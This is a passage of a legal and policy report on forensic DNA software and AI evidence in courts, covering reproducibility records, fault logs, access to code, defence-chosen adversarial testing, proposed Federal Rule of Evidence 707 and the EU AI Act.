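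These findings show what the standard permits, which may differ from what accreditors accept. The researchers chose the most permissive reading of the standard, three of the reports were older than it, and only Maryland's was presented as complying with it. Two of the five authors often testify as experts about such software. The sample is small because the public repository the researchers searched held only five reports, although 91 US laboratories use STRmix. The shortage of public reports is also a problem for a defendant whose laboratory has published nothing.

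A judge can apply clear limits without mastering the statistics. Such limits led courts to exclude results in Ortiz and Johnston. Jin and colleagues cite a third case, United States v. Lewis, in which the court used similar reasoning to admit some results and exclude others. A stronger standard could require every laboratory to publish the largest number of contributors, the smallest amount of DNA and the smallest share from any one contributor that it accepts, with the test results that justify each limit. It would also have to cover combinations, because a laboratory may have tested four-person mixtures and very small samples but never a very small four-person sample.

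### Records that let someone repeat the calculation

To check a figure, an outsider must first be able to reproduce it. That requires the exact version of the program, the instrument's data files, the reference profiles, the population frequencies, every setting, and the seed for the random sampling. With these, another expert should get the same figure to the last digit. If the result differs, the record is incomplete or someone has changed it. A match shows only that the record is complete, since the second run repeats any mistake in the first, so the expert then needs to try new seeds and other settings.

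Storing all this costs little, but keeping an old version of the program working is harder because computers change and licences expire. A laboratory can save the program and its operating system together as a single file, and require continued access in its contract with the developer. Online services are a more serious problem. If the expert in Weber had saved his prompts to Copilot, the other side could have read them but could not have repeated the exchange once Microsoft had replaced the underlying model.

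A laboratory should also test the program again after every change. A full validation study after each correction would be slow and might lead laboratories to put off installing corrections. A quicker check is to rerun a fixed set of DNA mixtures after each change. New York's laboratory could have learned this way how often its undisclosed step dropped a location. The check can catch only faults that a mixture in the set triggers, so developers should add an example of each new fault they find. That would have given the makers of STRmix a good chance of noticing when they reintroduced an old fault.

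A fault log is most useful when it gives the versions affected, the conditions that trigger the fault, the size and direction of the error, and the number of past calculations involved. Developers might object that an honest log makes them look worse than competitors who publish nothing. Courts or accreditors could largely solve this problem by requiring a log from every developer. Developers might also object that defence lawyers will quote faults that have no bearing on the case, but judges can handle this because an expert can check whether the conditions for a particular fault were present. A log helps people already convicted only if laboratories can search their old cases for those conditions and tell the defendants.

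All of these records depend on the data files from the DNA instrument, and a demonstration in 2026 showed that someone can alter such files without detection. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, so that changing even one peak height changes the code. The laboratory must lodge the original code with someone else, such as the court, because anyone able to replace both the file and the code could hide a change. A hash can't reveal changes made before it was calculated, so ideally the instrument would calculate and digitally sign the code as it creates the file. Building this into a new instrument costs little, but owners of older ones would need the manufacturer's help. Hashes and signatures don't detect contamination, because a contaminated sample produces a genuine file.

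### Access to the program and its code

Complete records are of little use to a defendant whose expert cannot run the program. Outsiders can examine software in several ways, and each tends to miss something that another would find.

| Form of access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program on chosen samples | Wrong results, whatever their cause | Rare faults, and the reason for a wrong result | Suitable samples and an expert's time |
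| Research licence | Error rates measured by people with no stake in the software | Problems specific to one case | New test mixtures, and less control for the developer |
| Open-source code | Coding faults that anyone may look for | Faults nobody looks for, and poor choices by analysts | Lost licence income |
| Code review under a protective order | Undisclosed steps and departures from the published method | How often a fault changes a result | Specialist work that each defendant may have to pay for again |
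| Independent verification | Faults in the design, code and testing, possibly before the program reaches casework | Laboratory errors and mistaken genetics | A large expense, repeated after major changes |

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, point out that reading code without running it reveals little about error rates. This was true of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Reading its code revealed an undisclosed step, but only later tests showed that the step had little effect overall.

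At 100 lines an hour, reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code would take 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work. A reviewer can save time by starting with the parts that discard data, combine locations or have changed since the validation study, but the terms of access can cancel out this saving. Abebe and colleagues report that in one case, TrueAllele's developer at first offered to show the code only on a read-only iPad and to let the defence take notes only with pen and paper. The defence obtained better terms after lawyers from across the country intervened, which few defendants could arrange.

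Developers object that disclosure would let competitors copy years of work. Abebe and colleagues reply that a protective order can prevent this, so trade-secret law gives no good reason to withhold code, studies or a working copy of the program. Their reply is convincing when the reviewer is a defence expert with no links to a competitor. But a protective order can stop that expert from telling the next defendant about a serious fault. A court could reduce this problem by letting reviewers tell the developer, the laboratories that use the program and other courts about any fault that changes a result, without publishing the code.

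Another worry about research licences is that outsiders will use the program badly and publish misleading error rates. This can happen, as when the false inclusions that Riman and colleagues counted for EuroForMix partly reflected the calculation method they had chosen. But they published their choices and results, so others could see the reason, and developers who disagree with such a study can respond by publishing their own. Refusing licences prevents good studies as well as bad ones. Abebe and colleagues write that some vendors have refused academics a licence while telling judges that their tools are subject to peer review.

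Open-source programs such as EuroForMix avoid the argument about secrecy. But a company that builds a product on open algorithms may introduce its own faults, so the public code doesn't prove that the product works. In a case such as Napoleon's, an expert could have run the same data through EuroForMix and compared the results, and a large difference would have needed an explanation.

Independent verification comes from industries where software can injure people. IEEE 1012, a software-engineering standard, describes reviewers who are separate from the developer in their technical work, management and budget. They check whether each stage, from the written requirements to the finished code, does what the previous stage called for. Developers of DNA software can object that forensic science has its own standards and that few companies in the field are large. The cost per case depends on how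 many cases use the software. A $2 million review would add about $3 to each of the 690,000 cases in which, according to its makers, laboratories have used STRmix. It would have added almost $1,500 to each of the 1,350 cases that used FST.

### Tests chosen by the defence

Even an independent study may use samples that are unsuitable for a particular case. Abebe and colleagues therefore want the defence to choose the samples, a method they call "robust adversarial testing". The defence picks features of the evidence that might affect the result, such as the number of contributors, the amount of DNA or the make of the laboratory's equipment. For each feature, it collects a set of test samples that match the evidence. If the crime-scene sample contained 100 trillionths of a gram of DNA, one set might consist of samples with between 95 and 105 trillionths. The defence also chooses a measure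 of performance, such as the rate of false inclusions, and a passing mark.

Writing A for the program, F for the family of test sets and Q for any one of them, the program passes only if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

A good average therefore can't hide a poor result on the kind of sample that matters. If the limit for false inclusions were 20 percent, EuroForMix would pass on Riman and colleagues' whole collection, where its rate was 17 percent, but fail on the four-person mixtures, where its rate was 32 percent.

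The method needs limits, because a lawyer could keep choosing test sets until the program failed one by chance. If a sound program has a 5 percent chance of failing each set, and the sets are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one of 20. Experts have listed more than 20 features that affect DNA software, and matching on every pair of 20 features would produce 190 sets. Abebe and colleagues recognise that the defence could choose samples on which the program is known to fail, and they expect prosecutors to challenge irrelevant choices. They leave open how a court should settle such a dispute. One solution would be for both experts to name the relevant features before either sees any results.

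Another difficulty is that, under the proposal, the program fails if there are too few samples to measure its performance with confidence. Showing a false-inclusion rate below 1 percent takes about 300 independent comparisons without an error. The public PROVEDIt collection has only several hundred mixtures of two to four people, so matching on two or three features may leave only a handful. A shortage of suitable tests is a good reason not to report a ratio in the billions, but it doesn't show that the program is wrong. Reporting the measured rate and its margin of error would be more informative than "fail", and Abebe and colleagues mention a version that reports the worst result instead of a verdict.

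Most defence lawyers would need an expert to do any of this, and US law does not clearly entitle a poor defendant to one. The people who know the software best usually work for its developer or for a crime laboratory. Abebe and colleagues propose public funding for technical staff in public defenders' offices and ready-made testing tools that let a lawyer enter a sample's features. They also propose that scientists sign statements describing a program's known weaknesses, which any defence lawyer could file. The statements would be the cheapest option, but they would go out of date as developers corrected their programs.

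### Proposed Evidence Rule 707

A party could try to avoid the reliability test for experts by offering a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition result but only "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the US federal evidence rules and has proposed a new Rule 707 to prevent this.

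The first version appeared for public comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have been expert testimony if a witness had given it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. Simple instruments such as thermometers and scales were exempt. The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish the text, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

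Many objections concerned the word "machine". WLF (2026), a comment from a US free-market legal group, complained that, taken literally, the term would cover a computer printout. But the rule also requires that the evidence would need an expert if a witness presented it, so it would not apply to a printed phone bill. The American Association for Justice raised the harder example of location data, which courts routinely admit but which may depend on calculations that no lay witness could explain.

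Other critics feared that the rule would favour parties who could afford technical experts, or that lawyers would use it to cause delay. Testimony published by U.S. Courts quoted a recommendation that the rule set its own standards for machines, because Rule 702 is worded for human witnesses. Furman notes a drawback, which is that the same output would then face different requirements depending on whether it was presented with an expert. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

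The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers a "product of artificial intelligence" and writes out the reliability requirements in full. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The offering party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

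A draft note to judges says they would usually consider whether the data behind the system represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar enough to the case, and what records it keeps, including whether someone could reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether those people and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through research licences, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that tests found a low error rate.

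These are better questions than the ones that decided Anderson, but under the note, judges need only "consider" them. Similar wording let laboratories meet ASB 018 without setting limits. Developers may also resist disclosure. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings under the rule to require error rates, training data details and validation studies, which the makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal.

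The rule would not apply directly to most DNA figures, because an expert usually presents them and Rule 702 already governs that testimony. It would have little effect on risk scores at bail hearings and sentencing, where the federal evidence rules largely don't apply. It would not apply in state courts, which try most US criminal cases, unless they adopted a similar rule. It is more likely to apply to face searches and tools such as Cybercheck, if police try to present the output without an expert.

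Another gap could appear after a judge admits the evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a US group that represents corporations and defence lawyers in civil cases, asks whether anyone can properly test the evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Under the draft, a party could use an expert to satisfy the judge and then present the output to the jury without one. The note suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Jury instructions have had mixed results in experiments, so this is a weak substitute for cross-examining an expert.

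The committee held panels of experts in Boston on 15 October 2026 instead of sending the revised text out for comment. The law firm Baker Botts' article *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised definition is unlikely to help, since it covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. That arguably includes a thermostat but may exclude a program that calculates a likelihood ratio. It might be easier to drop the definition and rely on the condition that a person giving the same output would have to be an expert.

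The panels also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, fabricated recordings that are hard to detect. If one party presented enough evidence that a recording was fabricated, the other would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned about the problem, but that few cases have arisen. In one survey, only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge. If such disputes become common, parties will probably offer scores from deepfake detectors, and courts will need to know how often each detector is wrong on similar recordings.

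The future of Rule 707 is doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Judges can already ask the draft note's questions under Rule 702.

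### The EU's AI Act and Ontario's proposal

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, so its duties apply whether or not there is a trial or the defence objects. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence, or to help judges research and interpret facts and law. Tools that estimate a person's risk of offending are also high-risk under certain conditions, and the Act bans those that rely solely on profiling or personality traits.

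Developers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. Those overseeing it must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Such a log would have shown where the two candidate lists in the Miles case came from.

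These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under them, a developer could still state a single average accuracy figure, which would be a poor guide to accuracy on a faint four-person mixture. Developers of systems for evaluating evidence or assisting judges generally assess their own compliance. The Act does not automatically give a defendant the logs or exclude evidence from a system that breaks the rules, so national courts would have to decide the consequences of a breach. It is unclear whether DNA software counts as AI under the Act, or whether calculating a likelihood ratio counts as evaluating the reliability of evidence.

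A proposal for Ontario's civil courts is closer to Rule 707 because it puts the burden on the party offering the evidence. A party relying on output it acknowledges came from AI would have to identify the software and show that its results were valid and reliable. In a dispute like Weber, an expert who could not say what he had asked the program would have trouble meeting that requirement. But the proposal concerns civil procedure, so it would not help a criminal defendant facing a DNA ratio.
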